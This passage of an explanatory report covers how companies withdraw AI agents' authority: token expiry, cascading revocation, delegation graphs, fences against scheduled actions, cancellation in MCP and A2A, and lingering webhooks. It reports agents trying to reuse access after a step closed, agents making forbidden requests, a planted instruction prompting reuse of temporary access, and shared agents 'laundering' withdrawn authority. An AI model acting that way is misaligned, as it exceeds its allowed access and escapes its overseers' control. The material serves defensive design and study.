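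Renewing a token every five minutes is much like checking with the issuer every five minutes. Either way, the issuer can refuse access only at those intervals, so a revoked grant can keep working for about five minutes plus the propagation delay. The main difference is that a service that checks with the issuer can also do so before a risky action, while a service that relies on expiry has to wait for the token to expire.

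Short expiry also doesn't help with static keys, which don't expire. A company could imitate expiry by creating a key for each job and deleting it afterwards, but Leon points out that this defeats the purpose if deletion takes effect slowly. If a job takes two minutes and the deleted key keeps working for another 23 minutes, a thief could use the key for 92% of its life after the company has finished with it.

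An intruder can steal data before even a five-minute token expires, and neither expiry nor revocation can recover it. The Drift export request came within a minute of sign-in. Revocation would have stopped it only if somebody had noticed the token theft within that minute and the service had been checking with the issuer.

A company could make the tokens expire even sooner, but the agents' access would be less reliable. An agent that runs all day would renew a five-minute token 288 times and a one-minute token 1,440 times. If the issuer went down for longer than the token's lifetime, every agent that relied on it would lose access. One-minute tokens may be worth the trouble for an agent that makes payments, but probably not for one that sorts support tickets.

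### Access that lapses without a regular signal

An issuer can also renew an agent's tokens only while it receives a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, that the agent's job is still authorised. When the signal stops, the agent loses access once its last token expires. If everyone forgets about the agent, its access ends, whereas with an ordinary refresh token it would continue.

The signal has to come from something that depends on the job's status. If the agent sends it, the signal shows only that the agent is running, and a forgotten agent could keep its own access. The company's project records would be a better source, provided somebody closes the project there. The most direct source is the manager, who could confirm once a week that the agent is still needed.

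When token renewal depends on a regular signal, the revocation window is the time the issuer waits without a signal plus the lifetime of a token. Suppose the project system sends a signal every minute, the issuer stops renewing tokens after three minutes without one, and each token lasts five minutes. If the project closes just after a signal, the agent can renew its token for almost three more minutes and so keep its access for up to eight minutes, or four if tokens last one minute. In an emergency the company would still need to revoke the grant directly, because a thief could use the agent's access for as long as the signals continued.

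The length of the permitted gap is a compromise. With a three-minute gap, a four-minute fault in the project system could cut off every agent in the company, including those still doing legitimate work. A gap of several hours would avoid most such failures, but each finished agent would keep its access for those hours. Weekly confirmation by a manager rarely interrupts anything, but an agent could stop halfway through the quarter because the manager was on holiday. The company would therefore also need to name a deputy.

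## Withdrawing authority that was passed on to other agents

When the manager revokes the invoice agent's tokens, other agents may still have access. The purchase-order agent, which chases missing orders for the invoice agent, has its own token and may have given some of its access to yet another agent. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent has changed its plan. Somebody therefore has to work out which agents should lose access, since sometimes only some of them should.

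### How one agent gets a token for another

The invoice agent could simply hand over its own token, but the purchase-order agent would then have all of its access. OAuth has a safer method, token exchange, which is defined in RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues). It could work like this:

1. The invoice agent sends its token to the issuer. It names the service where the new token will be used and the permissions it should carry, in this case only reading purchase orders. It can attach another token that identifies the purchase-order agent.
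2. The issuer validates the tokens and decides, according to its own policy, whether to allow the exchange.
3. The issuer returns a new token. This can name the manager as the person represented, the purchase-order agent as the current actor, and the invoice agent as an earlier actor.
4. The purchase-order agent uses the new token to read purchase orders.

The new token can be narrower than the old one, but the standard doesn't require it. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting its permissions and lifetime to reduce abuse, but leave the details to each issuer. The new token lasts one minute in one of their examples and an hour in another.

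The standard describes the exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the two tokens. An issuer may pass a revocation on from the old token to the new one, but this isn't a general feature of the standard. If the manager revokes the invoice agent's token, the issuer should refuse to exchange it again, but the purchase-order agent's token can keep working until it expires.

Checking every token with the issuer doesn't solve this. When the purchase-order service checks the purchase-order agent's token, the issuer will report it as active, because nobody has revoked it. The token's list of earlier actors doesn't help either, because the standard says services must not use it to decide on access. So even if the token shows that it came through the invoice agent, the service should still accept it after the invoice agent has lost its authority.

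Exchanging one temporary token for another usually doesn't produce a refresh token. But the issuer can provide one if the recipient needs access after the original credential stops working, for example to finish a job overnight. The purchase-order agent could then keep renewing its access long after the manager had cut off the invoice agent.

Delegation can also cross into an organisation that has its own issuer. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (Liu, 2026) describes how this combines token exchange with another kind of OAuth request. The agent gets a signed token from the issuer at the manager's company and presents it to the other organisation's issuer, which gives it a local token. The manager's company can't itself revoke the local token.

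### A proposal for cascading revocation

Cascading revocation spreads from an agent to the agents below it. Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, propose adding it to OAuth. Their proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards.

An administrator would send the issuer an agent's identifier, a reason and a "cascade depth". A depth of 0 revokes only that agent, and −1 also revokes everything below it. The administrator could also suspend the agent for a set time or remove only some of its permissions. The issuer would reply with a list of the affected agents, the number of tokens revoked and any failures, whereas RFC 7009 provides only the code 200. In Chen and Su's example, a single request revokes one agent, three agents below it and 15 tokens.

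However, the draft doesn't explain how the issuer would find the agents below the one it revokes, or how it would reach agents with tokens from another issuer. The security section reads only "TBD", although a single request that can shut down a whole network of agents would be an obvious target for misuse. The draft also seems rushed, since its example reply to a request with an unknown agent identifier uses error code 400, while its own table assigns 404 to that error.

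The draft is an individual submission, so it has no formal standing as a standard. It was due to expire on 29 October 2026 and appears not to have been renewed. It also competes with many other drafts. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), a participant in the OAuth working group counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months. The group had no agreed way to sort through them, and its chair said that documents the group had already adopted would come first. A standard for cascading revocation is therefore probably some way off.

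Some other drafts address parts of the same problem. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes building real-time cascading revocation from existing mechanisms. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) would let a security tool ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens. That could be useful in an emergency, but it would also cut off applications unrelated to the invoice agent.

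A cascade also needs a record of who received authority from whom. With token exchange, the issuer takes part in every step and could keep such a record. But *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving the path over several exchanges. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would let an agent pass on narrower authority without contacting the issuer each time, so the issuer might have no list of the agents involved. The service would still receive the whole chain of tokens, and could reject the chain if it learned that the issuer had revoked the first token.

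### Which agents should lose access

Revoking everything below an agent works if each agent gets its authority from only one source, but it can wrongly cut off a helper that several agents share. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a preprint, proposes a more precise rule based on a graph of who has authorised whom.

In this graph, each agent is a point and each delegation is an arrow from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it. Some points are trusted roots, where authority begins. An agent is authorised if at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root. If *G* is the whole graph and someone withdraws the delegation *e*, the agents that should lose their authority are:

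*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

Here "reach" means all the agents that can be reached from a root, and the backslash means "except for". The rule selects the agents that were reachable before the withdrawal but no longer are. These are the ones whose paths from a root all went through *e*. A computer can find them by tracing the arrows twice, once with *e* in the graph and once without it.

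Suppose the root authorises the invoice agent (A) and a budgeting agent (B). Both authorise the purchase-order agent (C), which authorises an agent that searches old contracts (D). The manager then withdraws A's delegation to C. C and D are still reachable from the root through B, so no agent should lose its authority. If the company revoked the whole branch starting at C, it would wrongly remove C and D, and the budgeting agent would lose a helper it was entitled to use.

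Now suppose there is no budgeting agent, and D belongs to another organisation. The only path runs from the root to A, then to C, then to D. When the manager withdraws A's delegation to C, only A is still reachable, so C and D should both lose their authority. But if the company revokes authority only for the agents in its own records, it will miss D.

The table shows which agents lose access under each method when the manager withdraws A's delegation to C. In the shared-helper example, all four agents belong to one organisation.

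| Method | A and B both authorise C | D is in another organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' rule | Nobody | C and D |
| Revoke the whole branch | C and D | C and D |
| Revoke the branch within one organisation | C and D | C only |

Chen and Su's draft has no way to request the withdrawal in the shared-helper example, because its requests name an agent rather than a delegation. An administrator could revoke C, but B would then lose its helper too. The administrator could instead revoke A, but A might still have other work to do.

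An agent may need to lose some of its access even when it should keep the rest. Suppose A let C read every purchase order and B let it read only those from one supplier. If the authority C received through A is withdrawn, C should keep only the narrower access. The company has to revoke the token that C received through A and decide separately for each permission whether C keeps it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that a shared agent could otherwise "launder" withdrawn authority by using its remaining approval to keep exercising it. They would require C to switch explicitly to authority that doesn't depend on the withdrawn source.

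The rule also assumes that the manager has a problem with one delegation, not with C itself. If an intruder has stolen C's key, the company should revoke all of C's authority, even if B still wants C's help.

### Withdrawing two delegations at once

Suppose A and B both stop needing the purchase-order agent on the same day, so the manager withdraws both of their delegations to C. If the company's software checks each withdrawal separately, it removes nobody, because C still has a path through B when only A's delegation is withdrawn, and through A when only B's is. Combining the two results still removes nobody, even though C and D now have no valid path.

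The software should remove both delegations from the graph before it checks who is still reachable. For a set of withdrawn delegations *R*, the rule becomes:

*T*(*R*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *R*)

The system can also process the withdrawals one at a time, as long as it updates the graph in between. It would remove nobody after the first withdrawal, and after the second it would find that C and D were unreachable. The error arises when it checks each withdrawal against the original graph, which could easily happen if two administrators acted at the same moment.

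Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut on 39,991 sets of two to four delegations leading to shared agents, sampled from 200 randomly generated graphs of 80 agents each. Adding up the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases, and up to five agents in the worst case. The researchers chose these sets to include cases where the error can occur, so the figure doesn't show how often it would happen in practice. But the end of a project is a likely time for it, because many delegations end together.

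### Earlier rules for databases

Databases had a similar problem long before AI agents. In an SQL database, a user with access to a table can pass that access on to others if the original grant allows it. When an administrator revokes the first user's access, the database can also revoke the access that depended on it, which is called recursive revocation. Anyone who also received access from an independent source keeps it, much as in Liu and colleagues' rule. A database has the advantage of keeping all its grants in one place.

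System R, an IBM research database from the 1970s, also took account of the order of the grants. Suppose A authorises C on Monday, C authorises D on Tuesday, and B authorises C on Wednesday. On Thursday, A withdraws the authority it gave C. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, D keeps its access because a path through B and C remains. Under System R's rule, D loses it because on Tuesday C had only A's authority to pass on.

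Both results are defensible. System R's is more cautious, since B may never have agreed to involve D, but it could interrupt work that B now relies on. It also requires a reliable record of when each delegation began. Zhu and Wang cite later research showing that the correct result can depend on the history of the authorisations, so the current graph isn't always enough to determine it.

Both 2026 papers cite a classification of revocations that Hagström and colleagues published in 2001. It uses three yes-or-no properties, which give eight kinds of revocation. Propagation is whether the revocation extends to those who received authority from the person losing it. Dominance is whether it can override grants of the same permission from others. Resilience is whether it leaves a lasting prohibition that outweighs later grants.

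Liu and colleagues' rule passes a revocation down the delegation chain, but it doesn't override other grants or prevent new ones. The ability to make new grants may matter more for agents than for people, because an agent can delegate automatically. If the manager withdraws A's delegation to C but A is still instructed to use C, A might create a new delegation a few seconds later. To prevent this, the manager would have to change A's instructions or block the delegation at the issuer.

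### Testing the rule on agent workflows

Liu and colleagues built their rule into software called VERA and tested it with LangGraph, a framework for building workflows from several agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, producing 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegation records. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. In 8, such sharing crossed organisational boundaries.

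The next test used 320 withdrawals selected because the affected agent had another source of authority. VERA preserved the shared agent in all 320 cases, whereas revoking the whole branch always removed it. Both results follow from the definitions, so they mainly show that the software applies the rule correctly. The repeated runs were deterministic, so the 320 cases are presumably 16 different cases repeated 20 times.

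In a broader comparison of 1,960 withdrawals, revoking the whole branch gave the correct result in only 35.7% of cases, and revoking the branch within one organisation did so in 49.0%. The second method missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost its authority. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so these percentages might be quite different in a company's own systems.

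Liu and colleagues also examined 28 LangGraph applications by other developers to get some idea of how common sharing is elsewhere. They extracted 47 graphs from the code, and 31 had at least one point with several incoming arrows. This makes it plausible that shared agents are common. However, the arrows show which step can follow another, and a step doesn't necessarily pass authority to the next, so the graphs don't show how often a withdrawal would affect a shared agent.

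VERA also produces evidence that another organisation can check without asking a central server. For each agent that keeps its authority, the evidence includes an intact path of signed delegations from a root. For each agent that loses its authority, it includes a signed list of all the delegations the agent had accepted. Every delegation on that list must either be withdrawn or come from another agent that is losing its authority. The two groups together must match a signed list of all previously authorised agents.

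This prevents someone from making C look unauthorised by leaving out B's delegation. VERA rejected all 260 attempts to omit a delegation in the LangGraph tests, and all 500 revocations signed by someone without the authority to make them. Checking the evidence for a graph of 2,000 agents took about half a second. That is too slow to do for every tool call, but the organisation can store the result and check again only when it receives new evidence.

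### When the rule isn't enough

Liu and colleagues assume that one valid path is enough to authorise an agent. This suits a shared helper, but not an agent that makes payments and needs approval from both finance and procurement. If finance withdraws its approval, the agent should stop, even if its path from procurement is intact.

Zhu and Wang cover both situations by listing the smallest combinations of roots that can authorise an agent. If either department can approve the agent, the list has two entries, finance alone and procurement alone. If both must approve it, the list has one entry containing both. When finance withdraws, the software deletes every entry that includes finance, and the agent keeps its authority only if an entry remains. The same method works if any two of three departments must approve.

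The rule also depends on a complete graph. If the company never recorded B's delegation to C, it will remove C by mistake. If it never recorded C's delegation to D, it won't know that D exists. VERA's signatures can reveal that someone has left out a recorded delegation, but not that a delegation was never recorded, such as when one agent copies an API key into another's instructions. VERA also doesn't protect against an organisation that signs contradictory records.

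Finally, VERA determines who should lose access but doesn't deliver the notice. If the other organisation receives it a day late, D can use its token for another day unless the token expires first. Jobs that D has already started have to be handled separately. Whether the other organisation has a legal duty to act on the notice is a separate question.

To estimate how many operations an agent could still carry out, Liu and colleagues suggest adding the token lifetime to the delivery delay and multiplying the sum by the agent's request rate. If D makes two requests a second, its token lasts five minutes and the notice takes one minute to arrive, the estimate is 2 × 360 = 720 requests.

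Short-lived tokens can reduce reliance on notices. If no agent has a refresh token, each has to renew its access by exchanging a valid token from the agent above it. If A then loses its authority, C can no longer renew through A, but it can still renew through B if B has authorised it. Agents with a valid path keep their access and the others eventually lose it, without anyone having to map the delegations.

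However, the delay can grow with the length of the chain. Suppose tokens last five minutes and the manager cuts off A at 12:00. If C renewed its token just before then, it has access until almost 12:05. Just before C's token expires, D could exchange it for a new one that lasts until almost 12:10. Each further agent could add another five minutes, and two agents that can authorise each other might keep renewing their access indefinitely.

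An issuer can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one exchanged for it. If every issuer along the chain did this, all the tokens that came from A would expire by 12:05. RFC 8693 allows this limit but doesn't require it. If the other organisation's issuer gives D a refresh token, D can keep its access until that organisation revokes it.

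## Stopping work that has already started

Suppose every token that came from the invoice agent has expired by 12:05, so no agent can make a new request with that authority. A supplier payment can still leave the company's account at 18:00, because the invoice agent scheduled it at 11:50, when its token was valid. The payment service checked the token when it accepted the instruction, and it may not check again before it sends the money.

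### How work outlives a token

One check is enough when a service acts on a request immediately. If the service stores the work for later, hours or weeks can pass between the check and the action. This happens in several common ways:

- A queued job waits until another program picks it up. That program often signs in with its own service account, so the agent's token plays no part.
- A timer starts a job at set times, such as every Monday morning, and keeps creating new work until somebody removes it. A webhook can do the same whenever an event occurs.
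- A reservation sets something aside, such as part of a budget, for a later step to use.
- A prepared payment has passed every check and is waiting for its date.

Zhou and Zhang point out that retries are another way work can continue after an agent's authority ends. If the connection fails just after the agent sends a payment request, its software may have no confirmation that the payment went through, and may have saved an instruction to try again.

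Zhu and Wang give an example, adapted here to the invoice agent, in which work continues even though every sign suggests that it has stopped. The company cancels the agent's task, receives a positive reply, revokes the agent's token and sees that the agent's program has exited. But a queue had already accepted a message telling another program to turn a reservation into a payment, and that program now makes the payment.

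Shutting down the other program isn't a safe fix, because it may be a shared helper that the budgeting agent also uses.

### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

An agent's client can ask a server to stop working on something, but neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, guarantees that the server will stop.

How a client cancels an ordinary MCP tool call depends on the connection. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), a client connected to a local program sends a cancellation message, while a client connected over the web closes the stream on which it was expecting the reply. Model Context Protocol recommends that the server then stop processing, free the resources it was using and send no response, but servers may ignore a cancellation message in some cases. For web connections, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* recommends stopping "as soon as practical" and forbids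 any further messages about the request, so the client receives nothing whether the work stopped at once or ran to the end.

Whether a running tool stops when it is cancelled depends largely on its own code. Model Context Protocol gives a Ruby example of a tool that checks before each step whether the client has cancelled. A tool without this check could continue to the last step. Even with the check, a tool will finish its current step, which is a problem if that step is a payment.

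MCP's Tasks extension is for jobs that take too long for a client to wait for a reply. The Agentic AI Foundation gives video conversion and database migration as examples. The server returns a task number, which the client uses to check progress. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) moved this feature out of the core standard, so servers can choose whether to support it.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* says that the server must acknowledge a client's request to cancel a task, but doesn't have to stop the work. The task's status may remain "working" after the acknowledgement, and might never change to "cancelled". If the work finishes before it is stopped, the status may change to "completed" instead.

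The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation request. That is convenient for a user who has lost interest in a report, but a company that is ending an agent's authority should keep the task number and continue checking the task's status. If the server requires authorization and the company has already revoked the agent's only token, the client can neither cancel the task nor check its status.

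A2A is similar. One goal of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state. This lets companies cooperate without revealing how their agents work, but the invoice agent can't look inside another company's agent to see whether a job has stopped. An agent can also refuse to cancel a task, and the specification defines an error for this. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* describes a successful cancellation only as ending updates about the task, "if supported", so an agent could stop sending updates while a job it had queued elsewhere went ahead.

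The protocol doesn't require an immediate stop because a server can't promise to stop work that has already passed the point of no return. But the acknowledgement is easy to misread as confirmation that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang cite *Stop Means Stop*, which found that work in agent frameworks sometimes continued after a cancellation or timeout, and sometimes ran a second time.

### Numbered periods of authority

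In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed a protocol for establishing that authority from one source can no longer cause anything new to happen. They call it "root-scoped" because it covers one root, such as the manager's approval, and leaves alone any work that other roots support. It works roughly like this:

1. The company numbers each period of authority. Suppose the manager's approval for this quarter is period 7. The company's records link every job, message and credential that relies on the approval to that number.
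2. When the job is over, the company marks period 7 as ended. From then on, nobody can issue, pass on or extend authority under it. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages in transit between them.
3. Each service where an effect can occur installs a fence that rejects any action relying on period 7. The fence checks the number at the moment of action, so a payment that the agent prepared last week fails when its date arrives.
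4. Each service accounts for everything it still holds from period 7. It also accounts for anything it accepted before its fence was in place.
5. If some of the work has another valid authority behind it, the company can move the work to that authority in an explicit, recorded step.
6. A separate program checks the evidence and reports that the authority has stopped, has not stopped, or is in an unknown state.

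Steps 2 and 3 are separate because a company can't update every service at the same instant. Suppose it ends period 7 at 12:00 and the payment service installs its fence at 12:03. A payment the service accepts at 12:02 still goes ahead. The service must then provide a receipt showing that it accepted the payment before the fence, and confirm that no further payments can follow from it. The order comes from the service's own log, so its clock doesn't need to agree with the company's.

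Messages in transit need a separate check because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. Zhu and Wang give each message a unique identifier. Every message sent under period 7 must match exactly one record showing that the receiving service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired. Comparing only the totals could miss errors, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

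Step 5 lets a shared helper, such as the purchase-order agent, keep a job that the budgeting agent could also authorise. The system must first confirm that the budgeting agent's authority is still valid and doesn't depend on period 7. The job must also stay unchanged, so nobody can use the move to make a larger payment. The move doesn't automatically include agents that the purchase-order agent has delegated to.

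The verdict is "not stopped" if any job is known to be live, even if other information is missing. If no job is known to be live but some evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is "unknown", and waiting longer doesn't change it to "stopped".

Most companies would probably get "unknown" if they tried this today. Zhu and Wang show that no outside observer can always tell whether the authority has ended at a service that provides neither a complete list of its pending work nor a fence. An MCP or A2A acknowledgement isn't enough by itself to show that it has. "Unknown" is still useful, since it identifies the service somebody needs to contact.

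### Testing the fence

Zhu and Wang tested whether the fence is what stops a late action. In each run, a worker program scheduled an action. The controlling program then sent a cancel instruction, which the worker acknowledged before attempting the action anyway. The runs differed in what else the controlling program did after the worker scheduled the action.

| What the controlling program did | Runs | Result of the late action |
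|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the work and ended the period of authority | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the work, ended the period and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |

In the middle row, ending the period prevented anyone from issuing new authority, but the action went through because it didn't need any. The fence still rejected the action in two further runs, one after the system restarted and one in which a program tried to act on records it had opened before the period ended.

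The test ran locally, without real providers, money or network requests. The "action" was an entry in a test file. The results also follow almost directly from the design, since a service that doesn't check the period has no basis for rejecting the action. So the test shows that the software applies the rules correctly, but not whether a bank or cloud provider could install such a fence or how long that would take.

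All 17 cases in the full set gave the expected result. A separately written checker got the same result in every case and rejected all 44 records the researchers had deliberately altered. The protocol's guarantee still depends on a complete list of services and truthful reports from each one. If the agent had copied its data to an unlisted service, the verdict could be "stopped" while work continued there.

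### Authority that ends within a task

An agent may need some access for only one step of a task. Santos-Grueiro studied this in *Lingering Authority* (2026), using coding agents and a monitor called PORTICO that sits between the agent and its tools.

In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests. A contract written in advance lets it request a second file if the work requires it. When the agent requests that file, PORTICO gives it a handle, which is a reference that works only for that file, only for certain actions, and only until that step closes. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's list of tools and rejects any later attempt to use it.

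PORTICO treats a step as over only after an event from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or a person's approval. If the agent writes that it has finished the step, or that it needs the file for longer, its access doesn't change.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same access at the same points but never withdrew it. Both completed the task in all ten runs and stayed within the contract's limits on files and actions. The agent tried to read the temporary file again after the step had closed. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, and the other system allowed all ten.

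The result was the same for actions that change something. In six cases covering changes to files, changes to a project's version history and network requests, a language model used its temporary access once and then received a planted instruction to use it again. PORTICO blocked the second use every time, while the other system carried it out every time.

As with the fence test, a system that never withdraws access will obviously allow its reuse. The comparison is still useful because the two systems did equally well until the step closed, so ordinary measures of success would not have revealed the leftover access. The comparison doesn't show how often agents misuse such access unprompted, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim it does.

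Closing access early can keep agents from finishing their work. In 185 runs of coding tasks that needed temporary access, agents finished 161 under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed list of permissions. In another 42 runs, they finished 31 under PORTICO and all 42 when nothing was withdrawn. Some runs failed because a step closed too soon and the agent either had no way to regain access or didn't ask for it. Tighter control may be worth a failed coding task, but a company might be less willing to have an agent stop halfway through a payroll run.

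It is less clear whether hiding withdrawn tools from an agent helps when the monitor rejects their use anyway. Across 20 runs, agents made 67 forbidden requests under PORTICO and 84 when they could see more options. In a smaller check, they made more forbidden requests under PORTICO (48) than with the wider view (39). The monitor blocked all of these requests, so rejecting forbidden requests matters more than hiding the tools.

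PORTICO handled one request at a time in these tests. If an agent makes several calls at once, one could pass its check just before a step closes and take effect just afterwards. Santos-Grueiro notes that the system must either process the closure before such a call takes effect or check the handle again immediately before the effect, which amounts to a fence.

### Work that starts when an agent falls silent

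Stopping one agent can also cause another to start. A company might have a standby agent that takes over the invoices if it receives no signal from the main agent for five minutes. This is a sensible precaution against crashes, but if the manager shuts down the main agent because the job is over, the standby will resume the job five minutes later. This is the reverse of the heartbeat arrangement for tokens, in which access ends when the signal stops.

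Lu (2026) writes in *Safe AI Evaluation* that the company must disable the task triggered by silence before it stops the agent. If the service has to keep running, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops.

Lu was writing about tests of AI agents, but the same problem arises in ordinary use. Lu proposes keeping a record of everything each agent starts, including delegated work, scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. A shutdown controller would use this record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It would also disable saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work. The agents must not be able to edit the record. Lu reports no trial of this design.

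The record has to be complete, or the company may not know that a standby exists. If the company can't tell which tasks belong to the agent, it may also have to interrupt unrelated ones. A fence will reject payments from an unknown standby if the standby relies on period 7. But if the standby has its own approval or uses a separate key, the fence won't stop it, and somebody has to find and disable it.

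In an emergency, the company may have to choose between stopping the agent immediately and first checking what stopping it would trigger. Installing fences before stopping the agent would reduce the risk, if the services support them. Otherwise, the choice depends on whether another minute of the agent's activity is likely to do more harm than whatever starts when it stops.

### Effects that revocation can't undo

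Revocation can only prevent future actions. If the invoice agent has paid the wrong supplier, withdrawing its authority doesn't return the money. Lu notes that a shutdown can't necessarily reverse a change to another organisation's system or recall information that an agent has sent outside its own organisation.

The same applies to data that an agent obtained legitimately. Zhou and Zhang point out that a stored result can remain after the agent loses access to its source. If the agent saved a copy of the purchase orders last week, it can still read that copy after losing access to the database. The company can delete any copies it controls, but it has to rely on other organisations to delete theirs.

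A new action, such as a refund or a corrected invoice, can offset some effects, but it needs its own authority. The invoice agent can't request the refund because it has just lost access to the payment service, and a fence against period 7 might also reject its attempt to release money it had reserved. Somebody else needs permission to clean up, ideally granted before the company cuts off the agent.

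Delaying an action that can't be reversed gives the company time to intervene. If all the agent's payments wait until 18:00, the manager has several hours to notice a mistake. The company can also withdraw the agent's authority during the delay, but a waiting payment will still go out unless the service checks that authority again at 18:00 or somebody cancels the payment.

When a company doesn't know whether a payment went through, it has to ask the payment service, and it should block any automatic retry until it has an answer. Sending the payment again may pay the supplier twice, while assuming it succeeded may leave the supplier unpaid.

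## Removing webhooks and capability metadata

After the company revokes the invoice agent's tokens and deals with its unfinished jobs, a webhook in the accounting system may still call the agent whenever a new invoice arrives. Other systems may still list the agent as available for work. The company has to remove these webhooks and records separately, often in several places.

### The two ends of a webhook

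A webhook needs a record in each system it connects. The accounting system has a subscription, which is an instruction to send a message to a web address for each new invoice. The platform that runs the agent has a trigger, which starts the agent when a message arrives at that address. Developers often call the subscription an outgoing webhook and the trigger an incoming one.

If the company deletes only the subscription, anyone who knows the address may still be able to start the agent. If it deletes only the trigger, the accounting system will keep sending invoice data to whoever controls the address.

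Revoking the agent's access token may not affect its webhooks or capability metadata. The agent presents its token when it calls the accounting system, but with a webhook the accounting system calls the agent, so the agent doesn't need to present a token. The accounting system could check before each message whether the subscription's creator still has access, but not every service does this.

The code-hosting service GitHub (2018) introduced an event that notifies an app when a user has revoked its authorization. Previously, the app had no way to detect this and might keep sending requests with the revoked token and getting errors. GitHub sends the notice through the app's webhook, so the webhook must keep working after the revocation.

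This has surprised developers on other services. In *Getting webhook events on revoking the access*, a thread on Zoom's developer forum, Sneh described successfully revoking an app's access but still receiving events. A reply suggested turning off the app's event subscriptions, but Sneh couldn't do that without risking other problems. On the HubSpot Community forum, a developer reported webhook calls for an app they had uninstalled and then deleted, assuming its webhooks would disappear with it. GitLab's feature request *Delete webhooks for revoked OAuth app* complained that there was no way to delete a webhook when a user revoked the app that had set it up.

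These are individual reports, and the services may have changed since. But they are a good reason to check for webhooks after revoking a token on any service.

### Triggers that outsiders can use

Arrakis Security's study of dormant agents also found that 22.9% of the agents had at least one unsecured trigger, according to Help Net Security. These agents couldn't verify the requests they accepted. Some would run for anyone who knew the trigger's address. Others accepted requests from addresses they should have rejected, or accepted the same request twice.

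About 76% of the enabled agents were dormant, and outsiders could start about a quarter of those through an unsigned webhook. If these percentages all refer to the same group, roughly 19% of all agents were both dormant and open to outsiders, which would be most of the 22.9% with an unsecured trigger. This is mainly because most of the agents were dormant, but it also means that Arrakis's customers could probably have closed most of the unsecured triggers without interrupting anyone's daily work.

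An agent that somebody starts this way can use any credentials and connections it still has. Revoking them all makes the trigger much less dangerous, but not necessarily harmless. Each run may still cost money, and Help Net Security adds that some agents could pass a task to a second agent, which ran under its own credentials and returned results that the first agent had no permission to get itself. An outsider might therefore be able to use a retired invoice agent to question the purchase-order agent.

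### Who can delete a subscription, and when it expires

A person's right to remove a webhook subscription on GitHub depends mainly on their role. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use data from Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services, instead relies mainly on the permissions of the app making the request.

| Subscription | Who can end it | Longest life without renewal |
|---|---|---|
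| GitHub repository webhook | The repository's owner or an administrator | No expiry date |
| GitHub organisation webhook | An owner of the organisation | No expiry date |
| GitHub App webhook | The app's owner or managers | No expiry date |
| Microsoft Graph, Outlook messages with their content | An app with a valid token and permission to read the mail | 1 day |
| Microsoft Graph, Outlook messages without their content | An app with a valid token and permission to read the mail | 7 days |
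| Microsoft Graph, OneDrive files | An app with a valid token and permission to read and change the files | About 29 days |

GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository webhooks* lists a webhook's settings, such as its address, its events and whether it is active, but none of them sets an expiry date. If the invoice agent had a webhook on a GitHub repository, the webhook could stay there for years, though an administrator could delete it at any time without the agent's token.

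An organisation owner has to find the agent's webhook before removing it. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for organization webhooks* warns that users can't list or edit webhooks that OAuth apps created, and that OAuth apps can't list or edit webhooks they didn't create. An owner's script for listing the organisation's webhooks might therefore miss the one the agent's app created. The owner should also check the organisation's settings page, since GitHub's *Disabling webhooks* directs owners there and mentions no such restriction.

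GitHub Apps, a type of integration that often belongs to an outside vendor, are harder for a customer to deal with. Each app has a single webhook, which its owner or managers can deactivate but not delete. If the invoice agent were a vendor's GitHub App, the manager's company couldn't deactivate the webhook, and the vendor probably wouldn't want to, because its other customers would presumably stop getting events too. The company would have to remove the app from its own account.

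On Microsoft Graph, every subscription expires unless the app renews it. Microsoft sets a different maximum lifetime for each kind of data, from one hour for a person's online presence to 30 days for security alerts. This limits how long a forgotten subscription can last, provided nothing is still renewing it.

Renewal is often automatic. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* describes a server that gives agents access to Outlook mail. Microsoft notifies the server before its token or subscription expires, and the server then extends the subscription. If Microsoft removes the subscription, the server deletes the subscription record but keeps the configuration for that mailbox. Automatic renewal is convenient while people are using the connection, but if the project ends and the server keeps running with valid permissions, it keeps extending the subscription past the seven-day limit, just as an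 agent with a refresh token keeps its access after a one-hour token expires.

### What happens when the creator loses access

If an administrator revokes the agent's Microsoft Graph permissions several weeks before its subscription expires, the service sends the app a request to renew its authorization, according to Microsoft's *Reduce missing subscriptions and change notifications*. Notifications may continue "for a while" to give the app time to respond, and then they pause.

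Microsoft doesn't specify how long notifications may continue after an administrator revokes the permission. The only firm limit is the subscription's expiry date.

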